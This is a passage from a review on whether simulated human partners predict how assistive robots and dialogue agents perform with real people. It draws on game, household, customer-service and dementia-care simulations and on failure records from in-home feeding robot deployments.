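The studies differ in their tasks, robots and measures, so comparing them cannot prove which features a simulated body needs. Still, in both the virtual reality and dressing studies, policies had trouble with human variation that was missing from their training. The policies tested in virtual reality were trained on simulated people with fixed heights and straight waists, and did poorly with people who varied in both. The dressing policy was trained on many body shapes but no moving arms, and arm movement was one of its problems. Some failures had little to do with the body. For example, varying the simulated person's height would not have revealed that a real sleeve stretches less than a simulated one.

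Training on many different bodies can help a robot handle variation, and so can measuring each person. The network in *RoBE* learned from blankets on a single body size, but it worked fairly well with 12 people because the robot received measurements of each person before it chose a movement. This works for someone who lies still, but a feeding or scratching robot would need to keep updating its measurements as the person moved.

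Newer studies do not always publish the results needed to compare performance in simulation with performance with people. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for feeding, grooming, bathing and preparing meals in 130 simulated homes. The system generates rules for each situation, such as turning a knife away from anyone nearby, and succeeded in around 95% of simulated trials. In the tests with people, five participants per scenario rated how safe, appropriate and satisfying the robot's behaviour was. Their ratings were good, but they do not show whether the robot succeeded as often with people as it did in simulation.

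Wu and colleagues also tested a version without these rules, which in simulation often brought the arm dangerously close to people. Participants in the feeding study rated this version lower, so the two versions ranked in the same order as in simulation. But the researchers did not let it handle a knife near participants. This was the right decision, but such precautions make it harder to check whether simulated scores rank policies correctly. If researchers test only the safest policies with people, those policies may be too similar to rank without a very large study.

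It is also unclear how far these results apply to target users. All participants in virtual reality and in the study by Wang and colleagues were under 30. Wang and colleagues assume that the person holds still, and they defend this by citing earlier work with people who have impairments. But Hao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Wang study, write that people with mobility impairments often struggle to hold an arm in a convenient position for long.

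People who need help dressing may have arms in positions that the simulation never included. Wang and colleagues varied the simulated elbow's inward and outward bend over a 40-degree range. If someone's elbow is permanently bent well outside that range, neither the simulation average nor the 57% success rate with young volunteers would show how well the robot could dress them.

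## Simulated partners and human partners in games, household tasks and dialogue

When a caregiving robot does worse with people than in simulation, the cause could be how the simulation models a person's behaviour, body or clothing, and these are hard to separate. In a video game or a typed conversation, simulated and real partners have the same controls, so different results come mainly from different decisions. These studies are also cheaper and safer than studies of physical care, so researchers can recruit more people and test more policies. But a collision on a screen hurts nobody, so participants have less reason to be cautious.

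### Cooking with copies and with people

In the cooperative game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on plates. The kitchens are often so narrow that the cooks block each other unless they coordinate. Researchers can train an agent, a program that controls one of the cooks, by having it play thousands of games with a copy of itself.

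In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves scored well with those copies but markedly worse with people. Agents did better with people if they had trained with a model of a human player, built from recordings of people playing together. Ranking the agents by their scores with copies therefore gave the wrong order for how well they played with people. A copy has the same habits as the agent, so playing with it doesn't test whether the agent can cope with a partner who behaves differently.

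Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, varied the kitchen layout instead of the partner. They generated layouts that led to different patterns of teamwork in simulation, then ran an online user study. How smoothly people worked with the robot differed significantly between layouts, even though the robot used the same planning algorithm throughout. This shows that layout affects real teams, but not that the layouts hardest for simulated teams are also hardest for people. The study also does not test whether simulation ranks different policies correctly.

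### Unit tests for rare situations

Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from software engineering to find rare failures that don't show up in an average score. A unit test is a small check that one part of a program does what it should. In one of their Overcooked tests, the partner is already holding a plate and a pot still needs an onion. The agent passes if it fetches the onion, however well or badly the partner plays.

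Some tests put the agent in an unusual situation, and others give it an unusual partner. A few require it to remember what the partner did earlier. The researchers write a test for each situation they think could cause trouble, then watch the trained agents play to find more such situations.

Each agent's test results were compared with its average reward when playing with 20 simulated people. Starting games from situations that had come up when people played together raised test scores without raising average reward, which fell only for agents that had trained with 20 simulated partners. In one comparison, training with a mixture of two types of simulated people raised average reward without improving test results. No agent scored above 65% on the tests.

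These results show that unit tests and average reward measure different things. They do not show which better predicts performance with people, because both come from simulated partners and Knott and colleagues do not report checking the tests against failures in games with people. Part of that check would be easy, because researchers could count how often each test situation occurs in the recordings of human games. They could then see whether agents that fail a test also lose points when a person creates the same situation.

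### Tidying a house with a robot

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated and human partners in a household task. A simulated robot and a human avatar work together to move two objects to new places in a house the robot has not seen before. The robot can sense where the avatar is but not what it intends to do. The robot has a map and can pick up objects instantly and perfectly, so most of the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of the avatar's way.

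The researchers trained six robot policies that differed in their training partners, and tested them with ten simulated partners, about two-thirds of which each robot had not encountered in training. They then tested two of the policies in a study with 30 people, who controlled the avatar with a mouse and keyboard. One robot had trained with a single partner that learned alongside it, and the other with three partners that followed fixed plans, such as always moving one particular object. Each participant did the task ten times with each robot and ten times alone.

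Efficiency in the table is the time the person or avatar would need alone divided by the time the pair needs, so 200% means the pair takes half as long.

| Measure and partner | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three partners |
|---|---|---|
| Success with its training partners | 98.5% | 78% |
| Success with the ten test partners | 51% | 72% |
| Success with people | 100% | 100% |
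| Efficiency with its training partners | 159% | 119% |
| Efficiency with the ten test partners | 106% | 102% |
| Efficiency with people | 134% | 123% |

Puig and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can indicate how policies will rank with people. They note that the robot trained with one partner was more efficient in both settings, and that the other robot did a larger share of the work in both. With only two policies, however, the rankings could agree by chance. The difference in completion time with people was not statistically significant, and the simulated efficiencies of 106% and 102% are very close, given how much they varied between partners.

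With the ten simulated partners, the other robot succeeded 21 percentage points more often, so a developer who looked at success rates would probably have chosen it. This advantage disappeared with human partners, and people finished slightly faster with the robot that had done worse in simulation.

According to Puig and colleagues, people reacted to the robot more than the simulated partners did. People worked out which object it was going for and took the other, or stepped aside to let it through. The robot trained with one partner greatly helped some simulated partners and got in the way of others, but people could adjust to its habits. Parekh and Losey's mathematical model of adaptation allows for this adjustment, whereas a partner with a fixed plan does not.

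Simulation overestimated how well agents would work with people in Overcooked because their simulated partners were copies of themselves, but it underestimated the robots in Habitat 3.0 because many of their simulated partners were unfamiliar and inflexible. No constant correction would therefore turn a score with simulated partners into a success rate with people.

Even with a perfect success rate, the robot bumped into the avatar in 12% of the tasks with one policy and 13% with the other. A participant at a keyboard could ignore these collisions, but someone with poor balance might fall if a real robot bumped into them.

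The 100% success rate also depended on people compensating for the robot, which target users cannot always do. Someone with memory problems, for example, may not work out what the robot is doing. For these users, tests with inflexible simulated partners could predict the robot's performance better than tests with able-bodied volunteers.

### Household routines written by a language model

The simulated partners in Habitat 3.0 have no preferences and no activities outside the task. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simulator, but a language model decides what the simulated person does from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., based on an invented personality and the day's earlier activities. The robot watches the start of an activity, guesses what the person is trying to do, and offers help. At the end of each day, the simulated person gives the robot feedback.

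Six people described their personalities and recorded their intentions for five days. The language model wrote a routine for each person from the description, and the researchers compared these simulated routines with the people's own. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the simulated routines scored 0.81 when compared with the right person's routine and 0.52 when compared with someone else's. Routines written without a personality description scored 0.55.

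This suggests the descriptions helped the model write more accurate routines. However, the researchers merged each set of intentions into one paragraph and removed the times before comparing them. A simulated person who exercises in the morning and cooks in the evening could therefore score well against a real person who does the reverse, but a robot trained on the simulated schedule would bring the wrong things at both times. With only six people, it's also hard to know how well the method works for people with unusual routines, such as someone whose day depends on when a caregiver visits.

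Two further studies with 25 participants each tested whether people could tell the simulated characters apart. Given a character's profile, participants picked the right day's activities from three options 76% of the time. They matched activities to descriptions of different characters with 71% accuracy. The characters are therefore consistent and distinct, but that doesn't mean they behave like typical people. Their personality scores also varied slightly more than is typical of real populations, which Ma and colleagues treat as evidence of diversity. This extra variation is useful for stress testing but could distort an average success rate.

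He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, used the same simulated people to compare robots that can ask a question before they act. They describe the simulation as validated, but the evidence they give is COOPERA's results, which are about whether the routines are plausible, not whether robots rank in the same order with simulated and real people.

The simulated people also make asking questions look better than it may be in practice. When the robot asks what the person wants, the simulator gives it the correct answer. A real user might misunderstand the question, answer vaguely, or not have decided yet. This could change which robot comes out ahead. PACT scores each robot by its clarification utility:

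$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

Suppose one robot never asks questions and gives the right help 50% of the time, so its utility is 0.5. Another asks 0.3 questions per step and gives the right help 80% of the time, for a utility of about 0.62. If real users' answers raised accuracy by only half as much, the second robot would be right 65% of the time and its utility would also be 0.5. Any smaller improvement would rank it below the first robot. The formula applies the same penalty to every question, although a question is a much greater burden for someone who finds speaking difficult.

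### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest comparison of simulated and human partners tested customer service dialogue agents rather than physical robots, but assistive robots also have to respond to people who are unclear, impatient or mistaken. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) analysed 483 conversations between people and an agent that handles airline and retail requests, such as changing an order. The agent, which ran on the language model GPT-5.2, succeeded in 61% of them.

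The researchers then replaced the people with language models and gave them the same tasks. Some simulators received only the task, while others also received a persona, a description of how the customer should behave. RealUserSim extracts personas from real conversations, and PPol evolves a program that writes them. The researchers' own method, CUE, converts a conversation into a list of numbers that represents the customer's behaviour and style, then turns the numbers into written instructions. In the results below, RealUserSim and CUE took their personas from the finished human conversations they were trying to reproduce.

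| Simulator | Running on Llama 3.1 8B | Running on GPT-5.4 Mini | Running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| PPol | 16% | 39% | 27% |
| RealUserSim | 18% | 50% | 29% |
| CUE | 26% | 70% | 73% |

The figures are success rates for the same agent. USP, a simulator not shown in the table, gave it only 7%. Depending on the simulator, a developer could therefore conclude that the agent almost always fails or that it succeeds nearly three-quarters of the time. Chance explains little of this difference, because with 483 human conversations it would move the real figure by only about four percentage points either way.

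Kantharuban and Mueller attribute 21% of failures to the user in the human conversations, but 83% in those with RealUserSim running on Gemini. One simulated customer never mentioned its order and told the agent to behave like a computer terminal. Another approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the change. Both would count as agent failures in a test that records only success or failure.

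### Whether the same failures occur

To check whether the agent failed in the same ways, Kantharuban and Mueller first built a list of failure types. A language model suggested the main cause of failure in each of 100 human and simulated conversations, and a researcher corrected the labels and refined the categories. They repeated this with two more batches of 100. The researcher changed only one label in the last batch, so they let the model label the remaining failures. The final list had 16 types, including changing the wrong item and refusing to identify a customer who had given enough information.

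They then looked at cases in which the agent was to blame for failing with both the real and the simulated customer. The best simulator scored 0.24 across 70 cases, on a scale where 1 means that the type of failure always matched. Guessing would score around 0.1 or less, since there were at least ten types of agent failure. The simulators therefore reproduced individual failures only slightly better than guessing, even when their personas came from the original conversations.

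The simulators did better at reproducing the overall mix of failures. With the closest simulator, about 18% of the agent's failures would have to change type to match the mix seen with humans. A developer could use such a simulator to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but not to find out which customers will experience them.

The study also compared how human the simulated customers seemed with how closely they reproduced the agent's success rate with real customers. When the simulators ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, an AI judge could nearly always tell the customer without a persona from a real one, and had the most trouble telling PPol's customers from real ones. Yet the agent's success rate was within nine percentage points of the human result when the customer had no persona, and 22 points below it with PPol's customers. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more human but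 also make them less cooperative or their request harder to follow.

The customer-service results suggest that a simulated partner can seem natural and still cause failures at the wrong rate. Researchers should therefore also be cautious about naturalness scores for assistive robots, such as RIGID's, and check separately the failures that the simulated partner causes.

Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that they did not test whether better simulators rank agents more accurately. All 483 conversations involved the same agent, so the study cannot show whether a simulator is harder on some agents than on others, such as those that ask many questions.

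### Simulated patients with dementia

Some people who need help with eating or dressing also have dementia, and may forget what they are doing or refuse to continue. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate such patients. The user chooses a stage of Alzheimer's disease, a care setting and an activity such as brushing teeth. The model writes what the patient says and briefly describes the patient's gestures and actions.

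Fourteen people with expertise in dementia care played the caregiver and rated 112 of the patient's responses for realism. The average rating was between about 3.5 and 4 out of 5. The experts also commented on 20 responses. Nine comments pointed out unrealistic handling of the task, such as a patient with moderate dementia planning several steps ahead. Five said the patient was too compliant.

Excessive compliance is a serious problem in a stress test because a robot could score well without ever dealing with a refusal. Someone who pulls away while the robot is halfway through putting on their sleeve creates a more dangerous situation than someone who politely asks for help. The ratings are also only expert opinion, since the researchers did not compare the simulated responses with recordings of patients.

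Other researchers already use simulated patients to rank caregiving agents. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue agent to calm a simulated patient and complete care tasks. During training, the software rewarded the agent when the patient's words, and labels such as crying, indicated that distress or resistance had fallen. On 200 new scenarios, the agent scored 0.82 for caregiving quality, compared with 0.74 for an agent trained with the next-best method.

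Six caregivers and four experts also preferred this agent to the alternatives they compared it with. Their preference is useful evidence that the automatic scores agree with human judgement of good care, but it doesn't show that the agent would calm a real patient, because the patients were simulated in both training and testing. An agent could learn phrases that reliably calm this simulated patient but have no effect on a person, and the caregivers and experts might still find those phrases kind and sensible. Testing the same agents with a different simulated patient would be an easy way to look for this problem before involving anyone with dementia.

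### Which simulated partners gave the right ranking

Only the Overcooked and Habitat 3.0 studies tested several policies with both simulated and human partners, so conclusions about rankings are tentative. In Overcooked, pairing agents with copies of themselves gave the wrong ranking, and training with a partner modelled on human play produced agents that worked better with people. This suggests that a simulated partner should learn from human behaviour and not share the agent's habits.

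In Habitat 3.0, the two robots ranked in the same order with simulated and human partners on efficiency, but not on success rate. People can often rescue a task that is going badly, but doing so takes time, so completion time may reveal differences between robots that success rates hide. Collisions and the number of times the person had to step aside could be even more informative.

A simulated partner's ability to react also seems important, but none of these studies varied it alone. Puig and colleagues' six policies would make a good test, because ranking all six correctly by chance is very unlikely. Researchers could rank them with the existing, inflexible simulated partners, then with partners that step aside and change plans in response to the robot, and finally with people. If the reactive partners produced the same ranking as people and the inflexible ones did not, that would be strong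 evidence that simulated users need to react to the robot.

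## Failures recorded when assistive robots were used in homes

Researchers can also check simulated tests by starting with failures that happened in people's homes and asking whether a simulation could have produced them. Unlike a replay, a record of real use can reveal a failure that the simulator missed.

These records come from five home deployments with at most five users in total. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, tested a feeding robot in a laboratory with eight people who had motor impairments, but only Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia, used it at home. Evans later spent a week with a different robot for *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The other three deployments come from three more recent studies.

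### Six meals on campus and ten at home

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot arm that can be mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user taps a piece of food on a camera image in a web app, and the arm spears it with a fork. The software then finds the user's face, and the arm moves the fork in a straight line to the user's mouth. Six people who need help eating each used it for one meal on campus.

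Over about five hours of eating, the feeding robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. Earlier work had suggested that 80% was enough for practical use. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) gives a success rate of around 80%, but only for entrees. The robot was much more reliable at bringing food to the mouth, succeeding 94% of the time for one participant and every time for the others.

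Participants resolved 47 faults themselves through the app, and researchers intervened 24 times, or about once every 12 minutes. Fifteen interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper, and nine were digital, such as restarting code. The first participant resolved 8 of 9 faults and the second resolved 2 of 12. (The paper's text swaps these two shares.) A third participant, whose device kept showing full-screen pop-ups, resolved 22 of 25.

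The fault counts leave out some failed attempts to pick up food. In the second participant's meal, the robot missed 13 times, but the table lists only 12 faults of any kind. Anyone comparing these results with a simulated failure rate would first have to decide whether a missed pickup counts as a failure.

Jonathan Ko, one of the six participants and a co-author of the paper, then used the robot at home for five days. He fed himself all ten meals, but the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only five meals and brought at least 80% of them to his mouth by itself in six. When the robot couldn't complete a step, Ko often moved the arm with buttons in the app.

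The success rate was 100% if success means Ko ate his meal, and 50% if it means the robot picked up enough food without his help. A robustness score for the robot's policy should be compared with the 50% figure, because the 100% figure also depends on Ko's skill and patience.

At home, light from windows and lamps, and reflections from pale surfaces, sometimes made face detection so unreliable that Ko did not want the fork to approach him automatically. Once, reflections on his forehead caused false detections, and a caregiver solved the problem by putting a cap on his head.

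The second cause was a safety rule. To avoid large swivels that might frighten the user, the software rejects any route to the food that turns the arm's first joint by more than 150 degrees or its second by more than 90. For some positions of the robot and plate, the software rejected every route, so the arm could not reach the food. Ko got around this by moving the arm to a different starting position.

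Finally, the camera's housing was damaged in transit, which changed the camera's angle. The distance between the camera and the plate varied by about 10 cm from meal to meal. With an angular error of 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, a 10 cm difference moves the fork 5 mm off centre ($100\text{ mm} \times 0.05 = 5\text{ mm}$), which is enough to make some foods roll away.

### Eighteen interventions in six meals

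*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that can feed someone, bring them a drink and hold a wiper near their mouth. Two of the paper's co-authors, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, each used it for three meals at home. The robot succeeded in 106 of 122 attempts to pick up a bite (87%) and 70 of 76 attempts to bring one to the mouth (92%). The published average success rates are slightly higher because they weight every meal equally.

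Researchers intervened 18 times, and an appendix describes each intervention. Jenamani and colleagues group the interventions by the part of the system involved, and count food stuck in ketchup as a hardware problem. The following totals are grouped by cause instead.

| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| The web page stopped working or lost contact with the robot | 6 |
| Damage to the marker that helps the robot find the mug | 4 |
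| Food stuck in ketchup or whipped cream | 2 |
| The arm fell, possibly because the voltage was too low | 1 |
| The software failed to report the position of the user's head | 1 |
| The user's pointing device stopped working | 1 |
| A software error affected one of the user's settings | 1 |
| A safety limit kept the fork too far from the user's mouth | 1 |
| The user wanted his food reheated | 1 |

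The last of these is not a robot failure, although the published total for web-interface problems appears to include it.

At most three of the 18 interventions involved people's bodies, their movements or the objects around them, which are what adversarial human policies and scenario search vary. Two involved stuck food, and in the third, researchers had to reduce a safety limit from 7 cm to 6 cm for one user. To reproduce these failures, a simulator would need a realistic model of whipped cream, or of how far that user could lean. Two users are too few to estimate how common each cause is, and one damaged marker accounts for four interventions, but the list is still very different from the failures that simulated searches usually find.

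Most of these problems interrupted a meal, which is also less severe than what an adversarial search may look for, such as a robot hitting someone. The exception is the arm falling, which happened once during the six meals, just after the robot had given the user a drink. The researchers also abandoned a separate meal because the arm fell. They suspected that interference between a router and a power supply had caused a voltage drop. They report that the robot remained safe and that they tested it thoroughly before continuing, but the success rates do not include the abandoned meal.

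The total of 18 also leaves out a few events that the researchers call pseudo-interventions. In one, the food moved away while the user was taking a bite, and someone stopped the robot. Stress tests are designed to find failures more like this one than like a frozen web page.

The users fixed other problems themselves. By default, users nodded to signal that they had finished drinking. One user dipped their head when leaning forward to take a sip, so the software registered a nod and the robot took the drink away too soon. That user switched to pressing a button. When the robot failed to detect a bite still on the fork, it went back to the plate for another. Users worked around this by telling it to spear an empty part of the plate, which let them try the same bite again.

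### Robots that the user steers

In the other two home studies, the user directed most of the robot's movements. Padmanabha and colleagues gave Evans a head-worn sensor that turned his head movements into commands for a robot arm on a wheeled base. In one task, he used the robot to move a blanket, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. Over seven days, he became faster at every task he repeated and needed fewer resets.

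A failure rate measured on the first day would have been too high for the last day. The drop was probably partly due to practice, but the researchers also changed the click patterns Evans used to switch between modes, on the third and sixth days. The study cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of these changes.

Evans also chose to wear the sensor on a chin strap rather than a baseball cap or headband, partly because the strap stayed in place during muscle spasms. Simulated people can have tremors or weak muscles, but a spasm that shifts the sensor is a different problem because it can change the meaning of every later command.

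*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in a 12-day deployment. A man with quadriplegia wore a sleeve on each forearm that measured electrical activity in his muscles. Software recognised the hand gestures he was trying to make and turned them into robot movements. It was up to 98% accurate, but researchers had to retrain it a median of twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed.

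To prevent accidental movements, the software issued a command only if at least six of 11 consecutive predictions agreed. If each prediction had an independent 20% chance of being the same wrong gesture, the chance of six or more such errors in 11 predictions would be about 1%. But if a sleeve shifts and the software starts misclassifying one gesture as another every time, all 11 predictions will match and the software will issue the wrong command.

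Yang and colleagues report that unintended movements were rare and usually small. However, a simulated user that makes random steering errors, like the one Fontaine and Nikolaidis used, would not reproduce an error that persists until someone retrains the software.

Scenario search could be more useful for the robots' automatic assistance. When Evans turned on a feature that lined up the gripper with an object, the software treated the matching object closest to the gripper as his target. This resembles the case where Fontaine and Nikolaidis's robot got stuck at the front bottle. Their search could place several similar objects close together and look for layouts in which the feature lines up the gripper with the wrong one.

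### Causes of failure and what simulations vary

The table below sorts failures from these studies by cause. None of the studies uses these categories, and some failures could go in more than one row. The judgements in the last column apply only to the stress tests discussed so far, including RIGID and the scenario searches by Fontaine, Nikolaidis and Bhatt.

| Cause | Examples from the studies | Do simulated tests vary it? |
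|---|---|---|
| User's motion | Leaning towards a drink registered as a nod | Arm movements and body shape, yes; movements mistaken for gestures, no |
| User's commands | Mistaken taps; muscle signals misread after a sleeve moved | Joystick noise, yes; mistaken taps and persistent misreadings, no |
| Sensing | Poor light; reflections; a damaged marker | Camera images for robots that handle objects, yes; the searches for assistive robots, no |
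| Hardware or network | A falling arm; a web page that lost contact with the robot | No |
| Objects and room | A laptop in the arm's way; no permitted route to the plate; food stuck in cream | Positions of objects, yes; sticky food, no |
| Set-up by caregivers or researchers | A camera out of line after transport; a safety distance too large for the user | No, except where it changes the positions of objects |

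Most of the gaps arise because an adversarial human policy can only find failures in the parts of the system that the simulation includes. A simulated test usually gives the robot's policy accurate information about the person and carries out its commands immediately. At home, the policy depends on a camera, a face detector, an app and a wireless network, any of which can fail.

Some of the recorded failures would have been fairly easy to find in simulation. The rejected routes depend only on the arm's geometry, the safety rule, and the positions of the robot and plate. A scenario search could vary these without simulating a person's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues' search found a similar problem, a layout in which their arm came too close to its joint limits. Researchers could also rotate the simulated camera by a few degrees in the same search to see when the fork starts to miss.

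The misread nod would take more work to simulate, because the simulation would need a person with a movable neck and a copy of the robot's nod detector. An adversary rewarded for making the robot withdraw the cup too early would then probably learn to do so by leaning the person forward. This failure should have a high naturalness value on RIGID's graph if the reference set includes people leaning forward to drink. RIGID was designed to find failures like this one, but it can do so here only if researchers think to include the detector.

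Researchers could test hardware and network faults by deliberately causing them in simulation. For example, a search could look for the worst moment to cut the arm's power, such as when the fork is just above someone's face. The simulation could show what happens when the arm falls without including the router or the power supply, but it could not predict how often interference between them would cause a fall.

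Recreating the recorded failures in simulators would test the simulators more directly. Researchers could set up the same plate, chair and user movements, run the same software, and count how often the simulated robot failed in the same way. If a simulator reproduced only five of 20 recorded failures, developers could see which missing features kept it from reproducing the other 15. Nanavati and colleagues have published notes on the events in each meal, which would be a good place to start.

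### Limits of the home records

None of the four more recent home studies lists a simulated robustness score among its contributions, so there is no such score to compare with their results in homes. Their robots also differ in kind from those in the simulated studies. Nanavati and colleagues' robot plans its routes geometrically and chooses among seven hand-tuned ways of spearing food, whereas RIGID's scratching robots use trained neural networks. A failure in Ko's home shows that a type of problem exists, but not that RIGID missed it in the policies it tested.

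Researchers also prevented some failures from developing. In both feeding studies, they could stop the robot at any time, and Nanavati and colleagues allowed anyone on the team to intervene if it behaved unexpectedly. The records do not show which of these events would otherwise have ended in an injury. The *FEAST* log lists no injuries in 76 attempts to bring food to the mouth, but even if the attempts were independent, that is compatible with an injury rate of up to 4% per attempt.

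The researchers' presence affected how people used the robots. Ko said that if alone, he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite whenever he finished a task. The robot would then have had to handle changing daylight and cold food. Two of the researchers lived in Evans's home during his week with the head-worn sensor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS researchers learn much from in home test of adaptive robot interface*.

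Researchers also changed the robots during the studies. Nanavati and colleagues updated their software between the campus meals, and an update after the first participant had finished made the robot 66% faster. Jenamani and colleagues replaced the damaged marker after the first meal, and the robot then picked up the mug in all 12 remaining attempts. These changes were sensible, but they mean that the results do not give a failure rate for a single, unchanged system.

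These users probably recovered from faults more easily than new users would, because Ko and both *FEAST* users helped develop the robots they tested, and Evans had taken part in many earlier robot studies. Jenamani and colleagues also chose meals partly based on what their robot could handle. One of Ko's caregivers thought his robot was still too limited for the foods he likes, and Ko said he would not use it for ramen.

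Care homes would provide more users, but they have produced little evidence about robots that touch people. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) write that most current deployments in care homes involve little or no physical manipulation. In a three-month trial they describe, unreliability and staff's lack of time hindered the use of Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks to residents. They recommend measuring a robot's recovery time after a fault as well as its accuracy. Recovery time would be especially useful to measure for a feeding robot, because a fault the user can fix in ten seconds matters much less than one that leaves them waiting an hour for a caregiver.

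Manufacturers and hospitals send regulators adverse-event reports when medical devices, such as powered exoskeletons, injure people. These reports could reveal failures too rare to appear in a week of home use. They can provide evidence that a serious failure happened, but they cannot give a failure rate because they do not include the number of times people used the device safely. People are also more likely to report a broken bone than a fault they learned to work around, and the feeding studies suggest that faults people work around are very common.
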